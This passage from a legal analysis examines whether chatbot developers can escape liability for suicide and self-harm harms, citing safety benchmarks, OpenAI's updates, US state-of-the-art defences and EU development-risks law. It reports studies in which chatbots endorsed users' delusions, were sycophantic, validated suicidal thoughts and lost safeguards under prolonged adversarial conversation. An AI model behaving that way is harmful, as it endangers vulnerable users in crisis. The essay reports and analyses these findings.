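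Only seven weeks separated the August and October versions, and the score on the psychosis test rose from 27% to 92%. Both were versions of GPT-5, so OpenAI cannot attribute the improvement to a new generation of model. The method it describes is fairly ordinary. It defined the kinds of harm, measured them, checked the definitions with clinicians, trained the model on better replies, and measured again. More than 170 clinicians helped over "the last few months", so the work took longer than seven weeks. But developers had been training chatbots on human-written answers for years, and the Raines' lawyers will argue that only the decision to ask the clinicians was missing.

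Long conversations are a harder case. OpenAI reported in October that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of long, difficult conversations. In May 2026 it reported another large gain on difficult long conversations, but still described recognising a risk that only becomes clear over time as "a difficult, long-term challenge". The two sets of tests were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable. A model can apparently do very well on one set of long conversations and still fail often on a harder one. This supports a developer's claim that no complete solution existed in 2025, though Clara needs only a partial one.

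Other safeguards arrived more slowly. In October 2025, OpenAI was still building a system to predict whether a user was under 18, so it could send teenagers to a more protected version (OpenAI, 2025). In a later update on the lawsuits, OpenAI described safety notifications to parents and new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) that adults could choose a friend or relative for the company to alert if its software and trained reviewers detected a serious concern.

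OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it was exploring a feature like this, so the feature took roughly nine months. Sending a message to a nominated person was possible long before. The company may have spent the time on privacy, staffing and false alarms. Those are legitimate reasons for delay, but they concern the burden of building the feature rather than the limits of the technology, and OpenAI would need records to support them.

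### Did other companies' chatbots do better?

OpenAI's figures compare its products only with one another. Comparing chatbots from different companies can help a court decide whether a failure reflected the limits of the field or one developer's choices. If two chatbots from the same period respond very differently to a user in crisis, the maker of the worse one will struggle to argue that nobody knew how to do better. That argument is much more believable if every chatbot fails in the same way.

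*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. For each conversation, an AI model drafted a list of about ten things a good reply should do, and the clinicians and counsellors revised the list and weighted each item. A model's score is the weighted share of the list that its final reply satisfied. Three AI models judged the replies, and at least one of them, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, was also among the models tested. The judges' majority verdicts agreed with clinicians' verdicts at least as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

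The best model scored 88.4%, the median 71.4% and the worst 41.2%. The clinicians' own replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians had the list in front of them. Nearly all the models avoided harmful content, with a median of 94.5%. They differed much more in how actively they helped. The best model met 74.6% of the criteria for de-escalation (efforts to calm the crisis), and the median model met 46.0%. The figures for safety disclaimers were 84.6% and 8.3%. Rein and colleagues conclude that a gap this size is "unlikely to be bounded by what the field can currently build".

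The disclaimer result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the drafting instructions required a disclaimer item in every list, whether or not a clinician would have thought of it. A developer could also reasonably doubt that disclaimers protect anyone. De-escalation is more relevant to an injury. The top score also partly reflects length. The leading model's typical reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the group, and the model fell to seventh place after an adjustment for length. That adjustment may be too harsh, because naming a crisis line or making a safety plan takes words.

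The study's independence is also open to question because Rein and colleagues did the work at Scale AI, a data company in which Meta bought a large stake in 2025, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first. However, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came last, and a panel with none of the same judges produced almost the same ranking. Because Llama 4 Maverick is an older model, the gap between the best model and the median is a better measure of what an ordinary developer could have achieved than the full range of scores.

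Rein and colleagues also looked for signs that the models could not do better. They paired each reply that failed a criterion with one that met it, and asked the model that wrote the failing reply to choose between them. The model could usually pick out the reply that met the criterion if told what the criterion was, but otherwise it usually preferred a reply that failed it. This pattern accounted for 85% of the lost marks. Most models were apparently capable of the missing behaviour, and better training or instructions might bring it out. But instructions alone may not be enough, since models given their own account of what was missing produced a satisfactory reply only 53% of the time.

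Aquilina and colleagues studied delusions, which are central to the lawsuits over the killing of Suzanne Adams. They built 30 fictional users from 40 reported cases and ran 4,200 simulated conversations with six models. Each conversation had 16 turns and moved from small talk to talk of suicide, self-harm or harming others. Every delusional user had a counterpart who was equally distressed but not delusional.

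Fewer than 5% of replies from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 endorsed a delusion to any degree. The figure was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53% and 61% for the other three models. Some of this spread reflects age, because the models date from 2024 to 2026. But Claude Haiku 4.5 came out in 2025, the same year as OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B, which were both at the high end of the range. This comparison shows that one company had largely solved a problem that others had not. OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B are fairly small models whose weights anyone can download, though, so a claimant suing a large developer would prefer a comparison with a rival of similar resources.

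Even the weak models usually rated the user's distress as at least moderate when asked to assess it. But OLMo-3-7B offered help at least once during the most dangerous phase in only 22% of delusional conversations, compared with 66% of ordinary ones. So a developer cannot assume that a model that detects distress will respond to it properly.

*K-Bench* (2026), a broader test, evaluated 33 models from 14 providers in 200 simulated conversations, which also included domestic violence and substance misuse. The leading models scored above 95 on a combined measure of risk, while weaker ones varied widely in how well they explored the danger a person was in. Instructions to behave more like a therapist mainly helped the weaker models. This finding is useful to claimants because a developer can rewrite a chatbot's standing instructions in a day.

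Some failures remain common. In DistressBench, models that had fully recognised a crisis still missed at least one recommended step towards outside help 35.3% of the time. The best model did so 15.9% of the time. Most of these replies offered some way to reach a person, but 5.5% of the sample the researchers examined offered none. One model returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a filter. The rate was 34.2% in conversations with a pattern of escalation but only 0.8% in those about planning a suicide.

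Chatbots in current use still differ from one another. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 the same opening message from a simulated teenage girl with suicidal thoughts. Later in its conversation, Grok gave her crisis lines but also validated her suicidal thoughts.

The evidence that a solution exists is weakest for long conversations. DistressBench's main test used conversations with at most five user messages. In a separate set of 20 adversarial conversations with one of Google's smaller models, each about 40 exchanges long, 18 contained at least one violation, most often sycophancy. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested downloadable models in conversations about medical advice and weapons, and found that they gave safe answers 85% to 100% of the time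 at first, but as little as 15% of the time after prolonged pressure. Unlike Clara, the people in both studies were trying to make the model fail. Still, if leading models of late 2026 fail in conversations as long as hers, her developer can fairly say that nobody had a reliable training method in June 2025.

### What would a second model have cost?

A developer that cannot train its chatbot to stay safe could have another model check the conversation. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, describing a version of this in September 2025. When a conversation became sensitive, OpenAI's system could switch to a more careful model for a single message and then switch back. Three months after Clara's injury, OpenAI evidently considered the cost acceptable, at least for a trial.

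The price of such checks has dropped rapidly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Epoch's tests cover mathematics, science and games, so the price of recognising a suicidal user may have fallen at a different rate.

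Rapidly falling prices help people injured recently, but they also help developers defend older cases. Suppose that in December 2026 a capable model can check a thousand messages for 10 cents (an invented figure). If prices fell 13-fold a year, the same check would have cost about 47 times as much in June 2025, or $4.70. A developer could reasonably have refused to pay that rate for every message from every user.

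However, a simple filter could have picked out the 1% of messages most likely to involve a crisis, so that the capable model had to check only those. In June 2025, this would have cost just under 5 cents per thousand messages sent, plus the small cost of the filter. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so flagging 1% leaves room for about 19 false alarms for every real case. ChatGPT already had classifiers that could have served as the filter.

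Inaccuracy is a more serious objection than price. Aquilina and colleagues had four of the weaker models assess the user before each reply. Assessing distress reduced harmful replies in ordinary conversations, but the benefit disappeared when the user was delusional. Assessing delusion and then writing guidance for the reply worked better, but one model missed 80% of the delusional messages, and another wrongly flagged 62% of the messages from users who were only distressed. Weak models are therefore poor judges of their own conversations, but a developer with access to a stronger model cannot use that as an excuse.

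A fixed safety instruction needs no second model and adds almost nothing to the cost of a reply. In the same experiment, it raised the odds that a model would direct the user to help by about 70%. It would have been a partial remedy at best, because it did not significantly reduce the endorsement of delusions.

### What does a later fix prove?

A fix released in October 2025 shows that the fix was possible by then, but whether it was possible in April depends on what caused the delay. OpenAI could restore an earlier, less sycophantic version of GPT-4o because that version already existed. Parental controls that a company expects to deliver within a month probably did not require a new discovery. Better training for long conversations is different, because the company may have tried several methods before it found one that worked.

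Hindsight makes all of this look easier than it was. A juror who has read OpenAI's October report knows which problem mattered and which remedy helped, while the engineers in April had many possible problems to work on. Internal records are the best protection against this mistake. They would show whether anyone had proposed the fix earlier, and whether managers turned it down for technical reasons or for others. (Which date a court should use when it asks what a developer ought to have known is a separate legal question.)

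American law also restricts what jurors may hear about later repairs. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code, in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*, covers measures taken after an event that would have made the event less likely if taken earlier. Evidence of these measures is "inadmissible to prove negligence or culpable conduct". The main reason is that people might hesitate to repair something dangerous if an injured person could use the repair against them. This rule could keep evidence of the October 2025 update from the jury on the Raines' negligence claims.

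Strict liability is different in California because of a case about a gearbox. In November 1964 Darrell Ault was a passenger in a Scout, an off-road vehicle, when it fell 500 feet into a canyon. He said the aluminium gearbox had broken from metal fatigue, but the manufacturer said it broke in the fall. Three years after the accident the company began making the gearbox from malleable iron. Ault's lawyers told the jury about the change, and he won $700,000.

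In *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), the Supreme Court of California upheld the award. It held that section 1151 does not apply to strict liability, under which a claimant does not have to prove negligence or culpable conduct. The court also doubted that the rule was needed to encourage mass producers to make repairs. It reasoned that a company selling tens of thousands of vehicles will not leave a defect in place and risk "innumerable additional lawsuits" just to keep evidence out of one trial. That reasoning applies at least as well to the developer of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

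Justice Clark dissented. He pointed out that carmakers make hundreds of changes to each new model, many of them to cut costs or improve sales, and thought it absurd to treat each one as an admission of a defect. Jurors who heard about a single change might give it far too much weight. Chatbot developers change their products even more often, so an unexplained update is weak evidence of a defect. But OpenAI publicly described its October 2025 changes as safety improvements and published figures on how well they worked, which leaves little doubt about their purpose.

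*Ault* makes the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product more important. If Judge Schulman decides in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service, the claimants will lose this exception along with their strict liability claims. If strict liability and negligence claims both reach a jury, he could tell jurors to consider the later update only for strict liability, but they may find that instruction hard to follow.

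Federal courts are less favourable to claimants. Most other jurisdictions have not followed *Ault*, and according to *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*, a 1997 amendment extended the federal exclusion to strict liability. Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court, so the same OpenAI update could be inadmissible in that case but admissible in San Francisco's state court.

But the federal rule allows evidence of a later repair to prove that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that it was. The justices in *Ault* noted that even in negligence cases, several courts had accepted a prompt repair as evidence that the improvement was feasible at the time of the accident. A developer that argues nobody could have built a safer chatbot therefore gives the claimant a reason to show the jury the safer one it built soon afterwards. To keep the October update out of a negligence trial,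 a developer may have to concede that the changes were possible and contest something else, such as causation.

OpenAI's public explanations may be admissible even where evidence of its repairs is not. A claimant could argue that the rule excluding evidence of repairs does not cover a statement that safeguards weaken in long conversations, because the statement only describes a problem. A judge might still exclude the parts of the same announcement that describe new safeguards.

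The rule also covers only repairs made after the injury. Adam Raine died in April 2025, before the October update, so the rule covers that update in his case. Mathias Habib died in April 2026, six months after the update, so his family can use it to support every claim, including negligence, as evidence of what OpenAI already knew how to do.

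## Does American law excuse risks that nobody could have known?

Most states excuse a maker from liability for dangers that nobody could have discovered at the time, at least when the claim is for failure to warn. The excuse does not cover dangers that specialists knew about or that reasonable testing would have revealed, even if the maker itself was unaware of them.

In failure-to-warn claims, ignorance of the risk matters more than the other arguments about technical limits. A developer that knows of a danger but cannot remove it can still warn people at almost no cost, so the lack of a known fix is a weak defense.

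### The asbestos and antibiotic cases

The New Jersey Supreme Court once refused the excuse altogether. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), workers and widows sued asbestos companies over lung diseases that take many years to appear. Some of the exposure dated back to the 1930s, and the products allegedly carried no warning before the 1960s. The companies said doctors had thought asbestos endangered only workers in textile mills, who breathed far more dust than people in places like shipyards. A Texas judge had concluded that the industry could have known of the danger by the mid-1930s. The New Jersey court assumed the companies were right about the history but still struck out the defence.

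The judges reasoned that strict liability depends on the product, not the maker's conduct, so asbestos without a warning was unsafe whether or not anybody could have known it. They were deciding who should pay, not telling the companies to do the impossible. They also borrowed the law professor Keeton's argument that if strict liability already covers a risk that only "some genius" could have discovered, it should also cover an equally serious risk that nobody could have discovered.

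The justices also had practical reasons. A company can insure itself and include the cost in its prices, which is fairer than leaving the loss with a sick worker. A trial about what scientists could have known in a given year would need experts in the history of science, and jurors might not understand them. Companies also influence what anyone can know, because the state of the art is "partly determined by how much industry invests in safety research".

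The point about research applies well to chatbots because developers hold the records of real conversations, while outside researchers mostly have to simulate them. If nobody knew in early 2025 how often long conversations went wrong, that may be partly because developers had not looked. OpenAI had no routine test for sycophancy until that spring.

*Beshada* lasted only two years as a general rule. Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, gave her the antibiotic Declomycin several times between 1960, when she was a baby, and the end of 1963, and her teeth turned gray. Articles going back to 1956 had reported that tetracyclines, the class of drugs that includes Declomycin, collected in the bones and teeth of laboratory animals. A 1959 article found dark stains in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses. The maker, Lederle, said it had not known that its own drug could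 stain teeth, and it did not warn doctors until December 1963. The jury found for Lederle.

In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), all seven justices voted for a new trial. Three of them had joined *Beshada*, but they now confined it to its own circumstances. They barely explained why asbestos was different, beyond describing drugs as vital to health. Under the new rule, a maker must warn of dangers it knew about or should have known about from information it could reasonably have obtained. If the maker claims it could not reasonably have obtained the information, it has to prove that. The justices thought this fair because the maker is the expert, often tests the product itself, and sells it for profit.

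California's leading case, *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), also concerned asbestos. Carl Anderson, an electrician at a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976, said that asbestos had damaged his lungs. A majority of the California Supreme Court held that makers could defend against a failure-to-warn claim with evidence that the risk was "neither known nor knowable" when they made or distributed the product. The justices asked, "How can one warn of something that is unknowable?" They thought the opposite rule would make a company the insurer of everyone who used its product. They also doubted that companies could buy insurance against an unforeseeable hazard, since no one could work out the premium. In an earlier drug case, the court had worried that such liability would discourage companies from developing new products.

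The insurance point is a fair reply to *Beshada*. But the New Jersey justices had noted that companies are already liable for dangers they could have known about but didn't, which are also hard to price. The *Anderson* majority did not directly answer the argument that companies would do less safety research if ignorance excused them.

*Anderson* represents the majority rule. In 1991, the California Supreme Court counted only "a small minority" of jurisdictions that rejected it, citing decisions from Louisiana, Missouri, Pennsylvania and Washington State. Seven years later, the Third Restatement also limited the duty to warn to foreseeable risks.

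But New Jersey and California differ on who bears the burden of proof in warning claims. In California, *Anderson* requires the claimant to prove that the risk was known or knowable, whereas in New Jersey, *Feldman* requires the developer to prove that it was not. If Clara, the hypothetical user who injured herself in June 2025, brought a warning claim and the evidence about what anyone could have known was evenly balanced, she would lose on that point in California but win on it in New Jersey. For design claims, California puts the burden on the developer, which has to justify its design under the risk-utility test.

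*Anderson* also left design claims open. Justice Broussard, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that a maker's ignorance of a risk may not matter when a claimant relies only on the consumer-expectations test. He cited a case about a tampon that had caused toxic shock syndrome in ordinary use. The trial judge refused to instruct the jury that the maker had no duty to warn of unknowable dangers, and the appeal court upheld that refusal. If a judge lets Clara use that test, she may avoid the dispute over what was knowable.

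### What counts as knowable

The law holds a maker to the knowledge of an expert in its field. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court in *Feldman*, a maker must therefore keep up with research and perhaps run tests. In fields that affect public health, it may also have to seek information about how people use its product.

A manufacturer may have to warn of a risk before the evidence is conclusive. The justices cited a case about the danger of smoking while taking birth-control pills, in which preliminary findings by two leading researchers were enough to require a warning. They said that complaints from a substantial number of doctors or consumers would also be enough, and eight doctors had complained to Lederle in 1963 that Declomycin was staining teeth.

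California's slightly different standard is based on the best scientific and medical knowledge that was "generally recognized and prevailing" at the time, which may exclude a lone preliminary paper. But the standard is stricter than negligence in one respect. If a company's own tests found no danger, it might be reasonable not to warn, and the company could then escape a negligence claim, but it would still be strictly liable if other scientists knew of the danger.

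Clara's developer therefore could not excuse itself by saying that it had never read its competitors' safety publications, or that its own tests had looked fine. It also had better information than Lederle, which depended on doctors to write in. A chatbot developer can search its own records for conversations about suicide and read the chatbot's replies. Users' privacy is a reason to do this carefully, but in October 2025 OpenAI estimated how often replies in real conversations fell short of its guidelines. A court could reasonably ask why a developer had not done the same a year earlier.

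*Emerging Legal Challenges*, a note by the law firm Husch Blackwell, rightly points out that the opacity of AI systems makes it hard to anticipate the full range of possible harms, but a claimant has to show only that the developer could have anticipated the harm she suffered. Testers can notice dangerous replies without needing to explain what causes them, just as doctors did with the stains from Declomycin.

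### States that have written the defence into statute

Some legislatures have made conformity with the state of the art a defence or something close to it. Arizona has a strong version. Under the Arizona Revised Statutes' *12-683. Affirmative defenses*, a maker is not liable for a design defect if it proves that its design conformed to the state of the art, a term defined in *12-681. Definitions*. The Nebraska Revised Statutes' *§ 25-21,182. Product liability action* provides a defence to claims about design, testing or labelling. The Iowa Code's *668.12 Liability for products* expressly covers warnings too, and requires the maker to plead and prove that it conformed.

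The Indiana Code creates only a presumption, which the claimant can rebut, that the product was not defective and the maker was not negligent. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *DTCI*, a maker that fails to plead the presumption loses it unless the other side agrees to litigate the point. The Florida Statutes' *State-of-the-art defense for products liability* gives makers even less protection, despite its title. It requires jurors in design cases to consider the state of the art, without requiring a particular conclusion.

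| State | Meaning of "state of the art" | Date that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Technical, mechanical and scientific knowledge "in existence and reasonably feasible for use at the time of manufacture" | When the maker first sold the product |
| Nebraska | "the best technology reasonably available at the time" | The first sale of the specific product to someone outside the trade |
| Iowa | Not defined in this section | When the maker designed, tested, made or labelled the product, or provided the warning |
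| Indiana | Not defined in this section; The Indiana Lawyer gives the best technology that is reasonably feasible | When the maker designed, made, packaged and labelled the product |
| Florida | Not defined, but the section refers to "scientific and technical knowledge" | The time of manufacture, not of the injury |

Nebraska's definition and the one The Indiana Lawyer gives are about technology, so they better fit the argument that no fix was known than the argument that the risk was unknown. Arizona's and Florida's wording refers to knowledge and could support either argument. A developer would have to check which one its state's statute supports.

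The word "best" also sets a higher standard than industry custom. The tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* had only done what most of the trade did, and would probably have failed Nebraska's test. But the same section refers to what is "generally recognized and prevailing" in the industry, which sounds more like custom.

### How specific does the known risk have to be?

Courts need to define the relevant risk more narrowly than the risk that a chatbot may say something harmful, but more broadly than the exact reply that Clara received on one evening in June 2025. Every developer has known of the general risk for years, so the defence would always fail under the broadest definition. It would always succeed under the narrowest, because nobody could have known the exact reply.

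In *Feldman*, Lederle's best argument was that staining by other tetracyclines, often at massive doses, did not prove that Declomycin would also stain teeth. In early 1963 the US drug regulator, the FDA, had told Lederle that there was practically no clinical evidence against Declomycin specifically. But in a November 1962 letter Lederle had proposed a warning for all its tetracyclines, and the New Jersey Supreme Court treated the letter as overwhelming evidence that the company already knew enough to warn. The court did not require proof that Lederle could have predicted which children's teeth would turn gray. Similarly, a chatbot developer can measure how often a certain kind of reply occurs even though it cannot predict any single reply.

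The purpose of a warning suggests that the risk should be described specifically enough for a reader to do something differently. Clara's lawyers might propose the description "In a very long conversation, the chatbot may stop referring you to help and start agreeing that your situation is hopeless." Someone who knew that could start a new conversation or call a friend.

Whether that risk was knowable by June 2025 is debatable. OpenAI had already written about emotional reliance and about an agreeable chatbot reinforcing negative emotions, but it did not publicly acknowledge until August that safeguards weaken in long conversations. Clara would answer that any developer could have found the problem by running long test conversations, without a scientific discovery. She seems to have the better argument on the public evidence, but a jury could disagree.

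A developer might also say that Clara was unusually vulnerable and that most users come to no harm. This resembles an old problem about allergies. The Second Restatement's comment on warnings refers to ingredients to which "a substantial number of the population" are allergic. OpenAI's estimates suggest that a small proportion of users, but a very large number of people, show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

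In *Anderson*, the justices discussed an earlier weed killer case in which a California appeal court had refused to require warnings of "unknown and unknowable allergies". That case does not help a developer much if it knows that vulnerable people use its chatbot, because even a rare reaction can be known.

### Does the clock stop at release, at each update, or at each answer?

The outcome in *Feldman* depended on when Lederle knew of the danger. The trial judge had considered what the company knew in 1960, when the child first took Declomycin. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that this was an error, because Lederle knew of the danger by the end of 1962 and still sold the drug without a warning in 1963. Even if the early doses were excusable, the company would be responsible for making the staining worse after that.

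A chatbot's reply is arguably like a new dose. The developer generates it on its own computers, at that moment, with whatever it has learned by then. Suppose that Clara's developer released its model in May 2024 and last updated it on 30 April 2025. The choice of date then determines which of OpenAI's publications count against it:

- If the clock stops at release, neither the August 2024 safety document on emotional reliance nor the May 2025 account of the sycophantic update counts.
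- If it stops at the last update, the first document counts but the second does not, because OpenAI published it two days later.
- If it runs until each answer, both count.

The third approach fits *Feldman* best. It is also consistent with *Anderson*, which refers to knowledge at the time of "manufacture and distribution". A developer is still distributing its chatbot whenever someone uses it. But neither court considered a product that its maker continues to control and change, so a developer could argue for an earlier date.

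Arizona's statutory defence depends on the date when the maker "first sold" the product, which is hard to apply to a chatbot that people use for free. A court would also have to decide whether each major update is a new product. If it isn't, a developer could defend a completely retrained model by citing the state of the art from several years earlier, which would be a strange result. Nebraska's statute refers to the "specific product involved in the action", which more clearly means the version that the injured person used.

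The date can also affect which evidence is admissible. Arizona's *§ 12-686 — Inadmissible evidence* bars claimants from using advances made after a product's first sale as direct evidence of a defect. An early date could therefore keep most of the research on long conversations from an Arizona jury, unless a claimant can offer it for another purpose.

Even if nobody could have known of a danger when a product was sold, under *Feldman* the maker may have to take reasonable steps to notify buyers once it learns of the danger. Iowa's statute also preserves liability for failing to warn of a danger discovered later. Lederle would have had to write to doctors, but a chatbot developer can show every user a notice within a day or so, which makes a delay of several months much harder to excuse.

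### Admitting a limit, and warning about it

Lederle's letters were the most damaging evidence against it. In 1975, a manager wrote to Dr. Feldman that the company had notified the FDA in November 1962, when the link between tetracyclines and stained teeth became "unquestionably demonstrated". He was presumably trying to show that Lederle had behaved responsibly, but his letter also helped establish when the company knew about the link.

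In August 2025, OpenAI stated that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. That statement may have the same effect. After it, the company can hardly call the risk unknown. Other developers would also have trouble calling it unknown, because experts are supposed to keep up with what others in their field publish.

An admission also strengthens the argument that the developer had a duty to warn, and publishing it on a company website probably does not satisfy that duty. In *Feldman*, the warning had to reach doctors, including those whom Lederle had asked to prescribe the drug. Few people in Clara's position read a developer's safety announcements.

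This gives companies some reason to keep quiet about what they find. But silence protects them less than it might seem to, because a claimant can rely on what a developer should have known, and the developer's internal records may come out before trial. If the developer knew of the danger and warned nobody, that failure to warn is the basis of the claim.

A general disclaimer probably wouldn't protect a developer. In *Anderson*, the California Supreme Court recognised that companies might try to escape liability with "overly broad, and thus practically useless, warnings". The *Feldman* justices wrote that a warning of a possible unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes has the same weakness in a case about suicide. According to *Anderson*, users should be able to choose to avoid the product or to use it in a way that minimises the danger. They cannot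 make that choice unless they know roughly what the danger is and when it arises.

Some of the warnings that claimants want do not depend on scientific knowledge. According to Husch Blackwell, the suit over Adam Raine's death alleges that OpenAI failed to tell users that it put engagement ahead of their safety. OpenAI may deny having that priority, but it cannot claim that it could not have known its own priorities.

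The developer can argue that someone in despair would have ignored even a more specific warning, so the claimant again has to prove causation. A good warning also does not defeat a separate claim that the developer should have built a safer chatbot.

As more people hear about these lawsuits, developers may argue instead that the risk is common knowledge. Under the Iowa Code, a maker need not warn of risks that are obvious or that foreseeable users generally know about. By late 2026, a developer could say that everyone has read about chatbots and suicide, a couple of years after saying that nobody could have known of the risk. People injured after the risk became knowable but before it became widely known would have the strongest warning claims. But the public may know only that chatbots can be dangerous, and not that the danger grows in long conversations. A developer that defined the risk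 narrowly when it claimed ignorance could not easily rely on that general knowledge.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

In October 2025 California's governor signed AB 316, which concerns a different excuse. The California Civil Code now bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". According to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), Krell, who wrote the bill, was thinking partly of cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide".

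Legislators acted pre-emptively. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) gives no example of a defendant who had succeeded with this defence. Its main example of an attempt is the Canadian case that Rane cites, in which Air Canada told a tribunal that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay a passenger $812.02 in damages and fees.

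AB 316 leaves developers almost as free as before to argue that nobody could have known of a risk. The technology industry group Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) reports that senators amended it on 2 September to clarify which defences and evidence it allows. As enacted, it permits any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault. OpenAI can therefore still argue that a user misused ChatGPT or that it could not have foreseen the injury, and claimants still have to prove every element of their case.

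The forbidden argument and the permitted one may sound much alike. Suppose an engineer testifies that nobody programmed the chatbot to endorse Clara's despair and that the behaviour emerged from training. AB 316 forbids the company from using this testimony to argue that the chatbot is to blame instead of the company, but the company may use it to argue that nobody could have foreseen such behaviour. The jury may hear that second argument, along with Clara's evidence that testing would have revealed the problem. The judge would probably have to explain the difference to the jury.

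AB 316 does not specify whether it applies to injuries that happened before it became law, such as Adam Raine's death in April 2025. That may not matter much, because OpenAI has reportedly defended itself in *Raine* by blaming Adam's history and his use of the product, and the law does not forbid a developer from blaming the user.

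## Does European law excuse defects that nobody could have discovered?

It does, but the maker has to prove that even the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. This excuse, the development-risks defence, gives no protection to a maker that knew of a danger and had no way to remove it. A new directive on product liability keeps the defence and extends it to AI systems placed on the market from 9 December 2026. (A directive is a European Union law that each member state has to write into its own national law.)

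### How thalidomide led to the defence

From 1957 a German company sold the drug thalidomide over the counter as a sedative, and pregnant women took it for nausea. Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* reports that about 4,000 babies in Germany were born with malformations. Germany responded in 1976 with a medicines law that made drug companies liable even for dangers nobody could have known about.

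The first proposal for a general European directive, published the same year, would have applied that rule to every product. In 1979 the European Parliament proposed instead that a maker could escape liability by proving that the defect had been undetectable. Member states could not agree, and the 1985 Directive was a compromise. Article 7(e) gave makers the defence, and Article 15 allowed any state to leave it out.

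### What counts as discoverable

Britain wrote the defence into its Consumer Protection Act 1987 in words that seemed more generous to industry than the European directive's. Under the Act, the test is whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission sued Britain because it thought this wording turned strict liability back into negligence.

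In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that British courts would read the Act that way. The court also explained that the defence depends on the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, including its most advanced level, and not on industry practice. The law presumes that the maker was informed of this knowledge, provided it was accessible.

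Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the court, explained when research is accessible using the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal that doesn't circulate outside the region. A European maker could not be expected to know of that work, he argued, but would have no excuse for missing an article in an international English-language journal. Tesauro also thought that one isolated expert opinion could be enough to make a risk foreseeable, and that the cost of removing a defect was irrelevant to the defence.

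The European rule is stricter than California's rule for warnings, which depends on what was "generally recognized and prevailing". A chatbot developer in Europe could not dismiss an early paper on weakening safeguards just because most researchers had not yet accepted it. The Manchurian example is also less persuasive now because, as Izquierdo Grau points out, machine translation makes it hard to plead ignorance of foreign research.

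Unpublished research is a bigger problem for chatbots, because a few companies hold much of what is known about how chatbots fail. A developer that finds a danger in its own tests and keeps the results private can hardly argue that the danger was undiscoverable, but a rival that never saw the results might still be able to.

#### The exploding bottle

Two national cases largely settled how the law treats a maker that knows of a danger but cannot find or remove it in time. In the first, a refillable bottle of mineral water exploded and injured a child, apparently because of a hairline crack in the glass. The bottler said that it used the best inspection methods available and that no method could catch every crack.

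In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to apply the defence to a bottler whose reused bottle had a dangerous crack. Everyone in the trade knew that reused bottles could develop such cracks, so the bottler's inability to find this one did not excuse it from liability.

#### Infected blood

In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people sued in England after catching hepatitis C from transfused blood and other blood products. Doctors had known for years that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of that time no test could identify which bags. The blood authorities argued that the defence was meant to cover undetectable infections like these.

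Mr Justice Burton disagreed, holding that a producer that keeps supplying a product once a risk is known does so at its own risk, even if it cannot tell which items are affected. He accepted that the defence might cover the first appearance of an unknown problem, but said it could not cover later cases.

A court in Amsterdam had reached the opposite result in 1999, in the case of a patient who received HIV-infected blood. The donor had been infected so recently that the tests then available could not detect the virus. The court found the blood defective but allowed the defence, even though the general risk was well known. Burton considered that decision and did not follow it. His view fits the purpose of strict liability better, because it makes the supplier bear a risk it chose to run. The Court of Justice, however, has never ruled directly on the point.

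If other courts follow those in Germany and England, the defence covers only the first of the four earlier arguments, that the risk was unknown. Suppose Clara, the hypothetical user injured in June 2025, had lived in Munich. Her developer could not use the defence to argue that nobody knew how to keep a chatbot safe over three weeks of conversation, that a fix would have cost too much, or that its rivals were no better. It also could not argue that nobody could have predicted the exact reply she received, for the same reason that the bottler could not rely on the individual crack.

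#### How the lack of a fix can still matter

A developer may be able to raise the lack of a fix at an earlier stage, when the court decides whether the chatbot was defective. European law defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Mr Justice Burton thought that whether the producer could have avoided the danger was irrelevant to this test. But two later English judgments on artificial hips, in 2016 and 2018, allowed courts to consider it.

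German courts also ask whether a safer design was possible. In a 2009 case about side airbags that allegedly went off when a driver hit potholes, the Federal Court of Justice added that if a danger was unavoidable, courts must still weigh it against the product's benefits and ask whether the maker should have sold the product at all. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot would probably pass that test, but the maker of a companion app marketed to lonely teenagers might not.

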